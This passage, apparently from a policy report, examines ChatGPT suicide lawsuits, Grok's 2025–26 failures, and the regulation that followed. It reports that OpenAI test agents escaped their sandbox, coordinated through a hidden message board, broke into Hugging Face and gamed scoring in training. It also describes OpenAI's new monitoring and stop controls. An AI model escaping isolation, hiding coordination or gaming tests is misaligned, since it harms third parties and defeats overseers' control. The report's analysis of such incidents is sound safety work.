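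The changes also differ in how much they depend on families. Parental controls work only if a parent and a teenager link their accounts, which leaves out many of the teenagers whose parents don't know what they discuss with a chatbot. Age prediction works without a parent's involvement, but it estimates age from how someone uses the account and will sometimes be wrong. Character.AI gave up the most business with its ban, which is the strictest measure.

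OpenAI took two attempts to retire GPT-4o. It removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, but many users protested and it restored access for paying customers within days. When OpenAI announced the final retirement, it said only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and a company can more easily withdraw a product for safety reasons when few customers still use it.

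In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of crisis. In a given week, about 0.15 percent had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which is over a million of its more than 800 million weekly users. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15 percent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The groups may overlap, and OpenAI warned that such rare conversations are hard to count. Any group that large includes many people in crisis, so the figures don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed or helped. But at this scale, even a small error rate matters. If ChatGPT mishandled the conversations of one in a hundred users who showed suicidal signs, more than 10,000 people a week would be affected.

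### Whether the new release gates held

The best public evidence is in OpenAI's system cards, which describe the safety tests of its new models. The GPT-5 card, published in August 2025, included a test for sycophancy, on which GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 (lower is better). OpenAI had therefore kept its promise to test for sycophancy by its next major launch. In the same card, OpenAI wrote that it was still developing reliable ways to measure emotional dependency and distress.

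A later test suggests that this gap mattered. In October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5 and compared the new and previous versions on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. It judged 91 percent of the new version's answers acceptable, against 77 percent of the previous version's. OpenAI had chosen hard cases, so the older model's 23 percent failure rate does not apply to all such conversations. Still, OpenAI was able to improve the model considerably within three months of its passing the August release tests. OpenAI then said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for future releases, and the system card for GPT-5.1 in November included them.

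These documents show that OpenAI runs the tests, but not that the tests can stop a launch, because the cards list scores without the score that would have stopped it. To confirm that, an outsider would need to see a launch that OpenAI delayed, or an internal record showing that testers objected to a launch and got their way. OpenAI has reason to keep such records private, but a court can order it to hand them over.

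So far the court documents contain allegations about OpenAI's release checks, mostly older ones. The Raines originally alleged that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o's safety testing in May 2024 to launch ahead of a Google product. They amended their complaint in October 2025 to allege that OpenAI had also loosened its rules for conversations about self-harm in the year before Adam died. Both allegations concern events before OpenAI's promises of May 2025, so neither can show that OpenAI broke those promises.

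More recent lawsuits do cover later launches. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI that share much of their text. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims and moving from one release to the next with insufficient testing. The complaints cite whistleblowers and OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face break-in, after which the company changed its training and release practices again. If these cases reach the stage where each side must produce documents, the states may find out whether a behaviour problem has ever blocked a launch.

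### Causation and delay

OpenAI answered the Raines' complaint in November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company called the death a tragedy but said Adam's full chat history showed it "was not caused by ChatGPT". Adam had told the chatbot that he had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, and ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

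Both facts would matter to a jury, but neither settles the case. California courts generally ask whether a defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in causing harm, and a death can have several substantial factors. A history of suicidal thoughts makes it harder to show that ChatGPT made the difference, but users with that history are also the kind safeguards are meant to protect. The referrals show that the safeguard worked many times, but also that each time there was reason to treat the conversation as dangerous, and ChatGPT continued it.

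The families also have difficulty proving that ChatGPT caused a death, because chat logs record what it wrote to the person but not what that person would have done without it. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy organisation that represents several plaintiffs, says that 15-year-old Mathias Habib had no history of mental health problems and that police found no family or emotional cause for his suicide. If that is right, OpenAI cannot use its argument about earlier risk factors in his case. The lack of another known cause is still weak evidence that ChatGPT was responsible, because teenagers can hide distress from their families and the police.

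The critics' case on delay is stronger because it depends on dates rather than on what might have happened. OpenAI reversed the April update in about four days once users complained. In its 2 May post-mortem, it acknowledged that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus. OpenAI introduced parental controls almost five months later and age prediction more than eight months later. Character.AI ended open-ended chats for minors 21 months after Sewell Setzer's death and 13 months after his mother sued.

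Some of that delay is understandable, because estimating the ages of hundreds of millions of people is harder than restoring an old version of a model, and a mistake can lock adults out or expose their data. But this doesn't explain why OpenAI offered ChatGPT to teenagers for so long without simpler tools such as parental controls, which other consumer products had provided for years.

### The lawsuits by late 2026

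In February 2026 a California judge agreed to coordinate 12 lawsuits against OpenAI, including the Raines', so that one court could handle their common questions. The order from the Superior Court of California (2026) covers cases first filed in San Francisco, San Diego, Alameda and Los Angeles. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs apply traditional product liability theories to a new technology. They allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions as well as suicidal thoughts.

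By July there were about two dozen cases, and the plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge to expect 50 or more. Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the litigation could last for years. In August the judge was still approving the lawyers who would lead the plaintiffs' side.

Other cases test how far a chatbot company's responsibility extends. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, and the executor of her estate claims that ChatGPT "eagerly accepted every seed" of his delusions, Courthouse News reported. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a related case while the state lawsuits proceed, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The ruling concerned which court should hear the claims and did not decide whether OpenAI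 was at fault. In a case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. With the eight October cases, courts in nine states may now consider similar claims at once. A state can seek changes to a product as well as money, and it is less likely than a grieving family to settle privately. These lawsuits may therefore turn some of OpenAI's voluntary safeguards into legal duties, though none had by mid-October.

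### California's companion chatbot law

California's SB 243 was the first major state law on the subject. State senator Steve Padilla introduced the bill in January 2025, after Sewell Setzer's death but before Adam Raine's, and it was close to a final vote when the Raines sued. Their lawsuit may have helped the bill pass but did not prompt it.

The law took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "companion chatbots", defined as those that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. This definition may include general assistants such as ChatGPT. Companies must have and publish a procedure to prevent their chatbots from producing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and must refer users at risk to crisis services. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is artificial, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and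 take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit material.

The legislature removed a requirement for regular third-party audits before passing the bill. The final law instead relies on annual reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, starting in July 2027, and on lawsuits by people injured by a violation, who can claim at least $1,000 per violation. Parents can read a company's published procedure, but nobody is assigned to check regularly whether the chatbot follows it. For its first 18 months, the law therefore depends heavily on injured users discovering violations.

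Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025 and vetoed a stricter bill on children's use of companion chatbots the same day. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counted nearly 100 state chatbot safety bills by August 2026. She argues for parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms, and warns that conflicting state laws would burden companies while doing little to protect children. McQue found that technology companies were helping to write such bills while seeking exemptions for some of their key products. The effect of these laws may therefore depend more on which products they define as companion chatbots than on the duties they impose.

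### Washington: an inquiry and an unfinished bill

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, opened an inquiry in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character.AI, Meta and xAI (the maker of Grok), to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit harm to children. The FTC can use the answers in a public report or a later enforcement case, but the orders do not require any company to change its product.

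Senator Josh Hawley introduced the GUARD Act on 28 October 2025 with bereaved parents beside him. The bill would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbot companies to verify users' ages, through government identification or another commercially reasonable method. Chatbots would have to state that they are not human at the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes. It would be a crime for a company to knowingly offer minors a chatbot that encourages sexual conduct or suicide.

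The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22–0 on 30 April 2026. The mothers of Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer attended, according to Tech Oversight (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter regulation of technology companies. Roll Call's *Ban on kids' companion chatbots advanced by Senate committee* reported that Senator Alex Padilla voted yes despite concerns about privacy. NetChoice, an industry group, warned that age checks would create stores of identity documents that criminals could steal. ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) objected that a blanket ban treats a 13-year-old and a 16-year-old alike.

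The bill was placed on the Senate calendar on 11 May, and the full Senate had not voted on it, according to the latest entry on Bill Sponsor, a website that tracks legislation. The House passed its own package of online child safety measures in June. A Senate committee advanced four competing proposals in August, including one on chatbots, and several senators called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. The two chambers had not agreed on how to protect children from chatbots.

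In November senators hoped to use the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes, to enact some child safety measures. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) describes one proposal in the Senate's draft, a bill by Hawley and Senator Richard Durbin that is separate from the GUARD Act. It would let more victims of online child sexual abuse sue the platforms involved. Durbin, the GUARD Act's senior Democratic supporter on the committee, retires in January 2027, the same month the current Congress ends. If the GUARD Act has not passed by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

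## Grok: three failures in 2025 and 2026

After its faulty update, OpenAI published test scores that let outsiders track some of its promises. Elon Musk's company xAI also made promises after its chatbot, Grok, failed in public in May 2025. Grok failed again in July and around the turn of the year. No law required xAI's promises, and nobody outside the company was responsible for checking them, so the later failures are the best available test of whether the promises worked.

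xAI also owns X, the social network formerly called Twitter. Users there can tag Grok in a post and get a public reply, which is why so many people saw each failure.

### May 2025: "white genocide"

On 14 May 2025 Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory about the killing of white farmers, in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said, in a statement quoted by Gizmodo, that somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. xAI said the change directed Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic.

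xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code. It would also add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without a review, and set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems missed.

xAI already had a review process, and whoever changed the prompt had got around it, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, so the review was not entirely new. xAI had also given the same explanation in February, when Grok briefly ignored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The Decoder noted that xAI blamed that change on an employee who had come from OpenAI. In May, xAI did not name the person responsible.

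### July 2025: antisemitic posts

Over the 4 July weekend in 2025, xAI added a line to Grok's published prompt telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* Late on 7 July, xAI also updated separate software that feeds instructions to Grok. The next day, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The episode lasted 16 hours, according to Maginative. xAI deleted posts, took the chatbot offline and apologised the following weekend.

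Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's statement blaming the software update, which it said had introduced "deprecated code", or old instructions that should no longer have been in use, and so made Grok too ready to echo users' posts, including extremist ones. xAI stressed that the underlying language model was not at fault. But Musk wrote on 12 July that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, and that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level".

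Both accounts could be true. The model may have absorbed extremist material in training, and the old instructions may have brought it out. But deleting a few lines of code would fix only the instructions, while Musk's explanation suggests that xAI also needed a better model. No outside review established the cause.

The promises made in May did little to prevent this. Publishing the prompt let reporters see the "politically incorrect" line, but it did not stop xAI from adding it, and xAI said the harmful instructions came through a different piece of software. The review step was meant to stop employees from acting without permission, but xAI did not suggest that anyone had done so in July. Either a reviewer approved the update or the review did not cover that kind of code. For 16 hours, the round-the-clock team missed, or failed to stop, antisemitic posts that anyone on X could read.

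The US Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) asked which safety tests xAI ran before updating Grok, and whether it had followed a different process in May. The questions addressed the main weakness in xAI's account, which explained what had changed but not why nobody caught it before release. OpenAI had explained this about its own April update, but the letter could not compel xAI to answer. xAI removed the old code and said it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posted it.

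### The turn of 2026: sexualised images of real people

In late December 2025, users began replying to photographs on X by asking Grok to undress the people in them, and Grok often complied in public. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January. Computer Weekly reported that 53 percent of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81 percent of those people appeared to be women.

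Some of the images showed children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate of at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated that figure from a sample, so the exact number is uncertain.

This time Grok's image editor did what users asked, so there was no rogue employee or faulty update to blame. X first held users responsible, warning in early January that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. In mid-January it also restricted the tool. IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) reported that Grok would stop "undressing" real people in places where this was illegal, which left people elsewhere with less protection. BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’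 Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026) cited a Politico report that the changes also did not apply to Grok's built-in assistant.

Publishing prompts and reviewing changes to them could not have prevented the images, because nobody had made an improper change. The monitoring team might have helped, but about three weeks passed between the first posts in the AI Forensics sample and X's restrictions. Vergnolle cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. To keep a round-the-clock watch, three people would each have to work alone for 56 hours a week. xAI may have employed its monitors on a different team, but outsiders could not check.

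The restrictions were unreliable. Reuters reporters found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people when told the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit material still on the platform.

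### What regulators did with existing powers

Sharing such images was already illegal in many countries, so governments could act without new laws. Indonesia and Malaysia were the first to block Grok, in the second week of January, and the Philippines soon followed. The blocks put immediate pressure on xAI, but all three countries restored access by early February in exchange for more promises from the company.

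In the United States, California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January. Later that month, 35 attorneys general jointly demanded stronger safeguards. Such letters warn of a possible lawsuit but do not bind the company.

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and a week later opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the act let it investigate the spread of images on X but not their creation by the standalone Grok service. The act generally does not cover images that a chatbot makes for one user without searching the web, unless they are pornographic, in which case the provider must check users' ages. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data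 protection law, opened its own investigation into X and xAI.

Ofcom sent X legally binding demands for information and, according to Digital Policy Alert, announced that its researchers would also test X and Grok in February and March using Ofcom's own accounts and devices. By October it had found a flaw, not directly related to the reports about Grok, that let some users see pornography on X without proving their age. X fixed the flaw, and Ofcom then narrowed the case to illegal content. As of 14 October, Ofcom had not issued even a provisional finding against X, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). The maximum fine is £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

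The European Commission opened its case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks of their services. The Commission is examining whether X properly assessed the risks of adding Grok (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle found that X's three annual risk reports never assessed Grok, and that one called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". If she is right, X broke a legal duty as well as a voluntary promise, and the law had let X decide what to put in its reports.

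The Commission had not announced a decision by early December. Even a decision against X might not settle the matter quickly. In a separate case, the Commission fined X €120 million in late 2025 after a two-year investigation, and X is asking an EU court to annul the fine. Cook and Chan (2026) reported in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that the US Justice Department had asked to support X's challenge.

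Unlike Cruise in California, X has no permit that a British regulator could suspend. Ofcom would need a court order to have X blocked in Britain. It would have to convince the court that the harm was serious and continuing, and it has said it is unlikely to seek such orders routinely.

### New bans on "nudification" tools

The clearest legal change after the Grok images was an EU ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed a bill to simplify the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, and delay parts of it, but the proposal contained no such ban, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Members of the European Parliament called for one in mid-January 2026. The Council, which represents national governments, added a ban to its version of the bill on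 13 March, and two parliamentary committees backed one five days later, according to Niestadt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Parliament and the Council agreed on a text in May, and the ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

This is stronger evidence than California's chatbot act that an incident changed the law, because that act was nearly finished when the Raines sued. The timing also fits Kingdon's idea of a window of opportunity. The bill postponed obligations that would otherwise have started in August, so lawmakers were under pressure to pass it, and supporters of a ban could attach their proposal to it. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, criticised the ban as rushed and argued that Article 112 of the AI Act already provided a proper process for adding one. A ban might therefore have come without Grok, but probably later.

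The ban covers more than apps built for undressing people. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes a provision covering any system for which such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", if the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. A regulator therefore would not have to prove that xAI intended Grok to make such images. But the part of the ban that protects adults refers to "intimate parts" and "sexually explicit activities", so its effect on pictures of people in bikinis or underwear may depend on how regulators read those words. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

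Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new rule or better enforcement of the DSA. The DSA can apply to Grok on X, but Tech Policy Press notes that it does not cover separate nudification apps, so the ban fills a gap. Enforcement had barely begun in early December. The day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

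Other changes were already on the way. In 2025 the British Parliament had made it a crime to create or request intimate images of adults without consent, and ministers only had to bring the offence into force, which they did on 6 February 2026. The British government had announced a ban on nudification tools in December 2025, before the Grok images became a scandal. Burton reported in *UK steps up action on AI deepfakes as Ofcom probes X* that the government confirmed the plan in January, though it was unclear whether the ban would cover general systems such as Grok. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 had already given platforms a year to set up a process for removing such images within 48 hours of a victim's request.

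### What outsiders could check

xAI can reply that each failure had a different cause and that it responded to each one. It can add that it published its prompts when several large competitors kept theirs private. X said it had "zero tolerance" for non-consensual nudity, and Musk accused Grok's critics of looking for an "excuse for censorship", according to Ars Technica's *UK probes X over Grok CSAM scandal; Elon Musk cries censorship*.

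This defence is partly fair. No review of prompt changes could have stopped people from misusing an image editor, and users who ask for illegal images are responsible for doing so. But X restricted the editor within weeks, so it could have tried similar limits before launch. xAI's three promises of May 2025 did not include testing new features for misuse before release, which might have caught the problem.

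The promises also differed in how easily outsiders could check them. Anyone could read the published prompt, but outsiders couldn't confirm that Grok was using it. Anyone with an account could test the limits on image editing, and reporters did. The review step and the monitoring team, however, were internal. If xAI had skipped reviews to release an update sooner, or cut the team to save money, it probably would have faced no questions until the next failure.

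X made more specific commitments to Ofcom in May 2026, in a separate matter. The Next Web's *Musk’s X commits to UK regulator on hate speech* reported that X would review suspected illegal hate and terrorism posts within 24 hours on average, assess at least 85 percent within 48 hours, and send Ofcom figures every quarter. X's first report showed that it had met its speed targets. Ofcom still had serious concerns about how X handled the material, so a company can meet such targets without solving the underlying problem. But Ofcom could at least compare X's figures with its promise, whereas nobody had figures for Grok's monitoring team. SpaceX, xAI's parent company since February 2026, later signed a White House accord that calls for outside auditors, but the accord is also voluntary.

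In July 2026 the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). If she wins and xAI lets the safeguards lapse, she could go back to court to enforce the order.

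## What OpenAI changed after its agents broke into Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face happened during an internal OpenAI test, whereas Grok failed in a product that anyone could use. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems. The AI agents taking the test escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. OpenAI had never planned to release the model mainly responsible. After the break-in, the company paused part of its training for two weeks, held back its largest planned training run and extended its safety monitoring to models still in development.

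### The missed warnings

The test, ExploitGym, gives agents 898 tasks that involve exploiting software flaws. There were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, but the agents rarely gave up. OpenAI meant them to work separately, but they used a shared service on its network as a message board to trade discoveries and divide up work. From 11 to 13 July they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied private code and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the break-in did not improve their scores. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, and they carried on because they wrongly expected the scoring to check how they had found it.

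In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI set out what its staff had noticed and when.

| Date (2026) | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission | Leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of the board in early July |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
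| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that an intruder had taken control of the shared service | Opened a security incident, rebuilt the service and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | Stopped the test and, on 20 July, linked it to the Hugging Face break-in |
| 21 July | | Disclosed its role publicly |

The decision of 27 June is the hardest to defend. By then, two weeks before anything happened to Hugging Face, the responders had worked out that agents were leaving each other messages and using the shared service to move through the network. OpenAI left this alert out of the 16-entry timeline in its blog post about the incident, though the technical report includes it.

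The 5 July response failed for a different reason. The people in charge did not know the message board existed, so they treated the problem as a security flaw and fixed the flaw. Rebuilding the service wiped the board, but by 8 July the agents had a new one and a new route to the internet. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI realised that its agents were involved. OpenAI has acknowledged that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

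### What the rules covered before July

OpenAI already had a safety framework, a published document in which a developer states which risks it tests for and what it will do at each level of risk. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covered three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that accelerates AI research. Each had two thresholds, High and Critical. If a model reached High, OpenAI had to have safeguards in place before release and security controls during development. If a model reached Critical, OpenAI also needed safeguards during development, even if it planned no release, and had to halt development until it had specified them.

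A model could reach Critical for cyberattacks if it could either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, its main public model at the time, as High. That model played a minor part in the break-in, and a research model of similar scale did most of the damage.

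The Preparedness Framework anticipated something like the July incident. It warned that a model with High cyber capability that could also work alone for long periods might get past sandboxing (the isolation of a running program) or monitoring, and so undermine OpenAI's control of every other risk. But it required safeguards against a model's own misbehaviour only for "large-scale internal deployment", and just a few employees used the research model. A check before release would not have caught the problem either, because nobody intended to release the model. On 28 May, two days after agents had got around the block on internet access, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework explaining how its practices matched new laws in California and the EU. The new document still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

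OpenAI did more than the framework required. It monitored many of its frontier training runs (those for its most capable models) and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not the tests that led to the break-in. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated the model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

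OpenAI had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests. This was reasonable, because testers learn little about whether a model can attack systems if it refuses to try. But it made the test much riskier than ordinary use of the same model. OpenAI later found that its standard ChatGPT setup could cut a model's tendency to attack surrounding systems more than a hundredfold. When a test has to run without such protections, its safety depends on isolating the model and monitoring it.

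### What OpenAI stopped and restarted

On 20 July OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running anywhere in the company. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. When OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role, it said it accepted that stricter controls would slow its research.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes a much wider halt. Immediately after the incident, the company stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a limited, more secure way to execute code, then reviewed the remaining jobs one by one before letting any resume, giving priority to safety research. In early July, by contrast, OpenAI had restarted its cyber tests two days after discovering that an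 intruder had taken over a central service.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. This score-based training had made ChatGPT flatter its users in 2025. The pause addressed a deeper cause than the faulty isolation, because some of the July behaviour had developed in training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a high score, which reinforced the cheating. OpenAI's review found that such behaviour had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

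OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. It wrote on 26 August that the large run was still on hold, and restarted it two days later, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September. OpenAI said it had put new safety and security requirements in place before restarting the large run, but it gave outsiders no measure for judging whether the run met them.

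### Monitoring and the 30-minute rule

The new monitoring uses simple detectors to examine the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. The detectors pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated systems, which review the model's written reasoning and actions for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol undergoes reinforcement learning or testing that involves tools.

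OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used to run the monitored models, though the figure varies widely between jobs. OpenAI needs this extra computing power for as long as the monitoring rule lasts, which gives it a reason to narrow the rule later.

The events of 27 June showed that an alert is useful only if somebody acts on it, so OpenAI set two time limits. The system should issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Staff now have to justify letting a test continue, whereas previously it continued unless someone made the case for stopping it. An hour is slow for software but would have been fast enough in July, when the agents took almost 13 hours to get from one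 Hugging Face server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers.

OpenAI calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Like Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, this was a company's own test on a known failure, and OpenAI acknowledged using hindsight to improve the monitors. Such an alert might not have prevented the break-in, since OpenAI's staff had already received an alert two weeks before it happened.

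### A second escape in September

A better test came on 20 September, when an agent in a training exercise found a gap in its isolation and sent a question to a chatbot outside the company. According to OpenAI's account, as reported by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), the monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the job two and a half hours after the review began.

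The monitoring therefore worked well, but the response was poor. Unauthorised internet access would seem to count as the most severe kind of alert, and if it does, staff took about five times as long to respond as the rule allows. OpenAI's next steps were more encouraging. It stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated, and added two independent barriers. In June, by contrast, it had let a test continue after a more alarming discovery.

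In November OpenAI announced a central system for stopping research models. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and cuts off the models if the system itself fails. Researchers do not have to build a stop function into their own programs. The system helps when staff want to stop a job quickly, but it would have made no difference on 27 June, when they decided not to stop one. OpenAI has partly addressed that problem by making the stop automatic when monitoring detects that a research model has reached the internet.

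### How the safety framework changed

On 18 August OpenAI promised to "evolve" its Preparedness Framework and to involve outside organisations. It has since spread the revision over several documents. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case like those California now requires for driverless cars, but OpenAI called that an aspiration and was still working on a framework to formalise the practice.

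OpenAI published *Securing our frontier model training environment* on 23 October, after it had moved training into an offline environment and set its strongest models to attack the barriers. The models found ways out of isolated machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate. Finding these flaws through deliberate attacks is much better than through a break-in, but they suggest that isolation alone will not contain such models for long.

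OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by OpenAI's staff, and public release. According to 日本時事新聞, a model has to pass a safety review before entering the next stage, and the review covers both the model and its safeguards. OpenAI wrote that it could not yet rely on a model's training alone to prevent harm during research, so at that stage it depends mainly on isolation and monitoring.

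| Stage | Before July 2026 | By November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | Security controls for models rated High; monitoring of many training runs, but not of the July tests | Training without an internet connection; monitoring of all frontier models; an automatic stop if one gets online |
| Use by OpenAI's staff | Safeguards against misbehaviour in large-scale use of models rated High for cyberattacks | Tests of the model's behaviour before staff get access; monitoring of all frontier models |
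| Public release | Safeguards against misuse for models rated High | The same, plus monitoring of Astra-class models that can stop unauthorised actions |

OpenAI's 2025 framework already required controls before release for models at the Critical level, and OpenAI now applies such controls to less capable models. It monitors the training and testing of models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which it rated High, even if it never intends to sell them. The stage when staff use a model internally may carry the greatest risk, because the model is then outside the isolated environment and can reach the internet, internal messages and OpenAI's source code.

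OpenAI still does most of the checking itself. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders oversees the framework and makes recommendations, which senior management can reject. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. The Next Web reported that in July OpenAI had dissolved the preparedness team, which was responsible for the framework. Peters and Hogwood's findings about federal agencies suggest that a reform lasts longer when an organisation supports it, so it matters who has taken over that team's work. Outside groups began assessing OpenAI's monitoring and safeguards in November, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

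### The break-in or Astra?

OpenAI had another reason to tighten its rules that summer. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in an upcoming model, Astra. It paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Astra had played no part in the break-in, and OpenAI has consistently described the break-in and the Astra finding as separate causes of its new safeguards. Its executives also denied that the August changes were damage control, according to The Next Web. Pachocki cited an urgent need to prepare for such capabilities appearing elsewhere.

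OpenAI blocked the test, shut down the research model and halted risky jobs in July, before it had reached its conclusion about Astra, so that conclusion can't have prompted those steps. The later rules address weaknesses that OpenAI found in its review. Nobody was monitoring the tests, and staff had let one continue after an alert. The company then required monitoring of tests and told staff to pause when in doubt. OpenAI would not have learned of either weakness from a high score for Astra on a cyber test.

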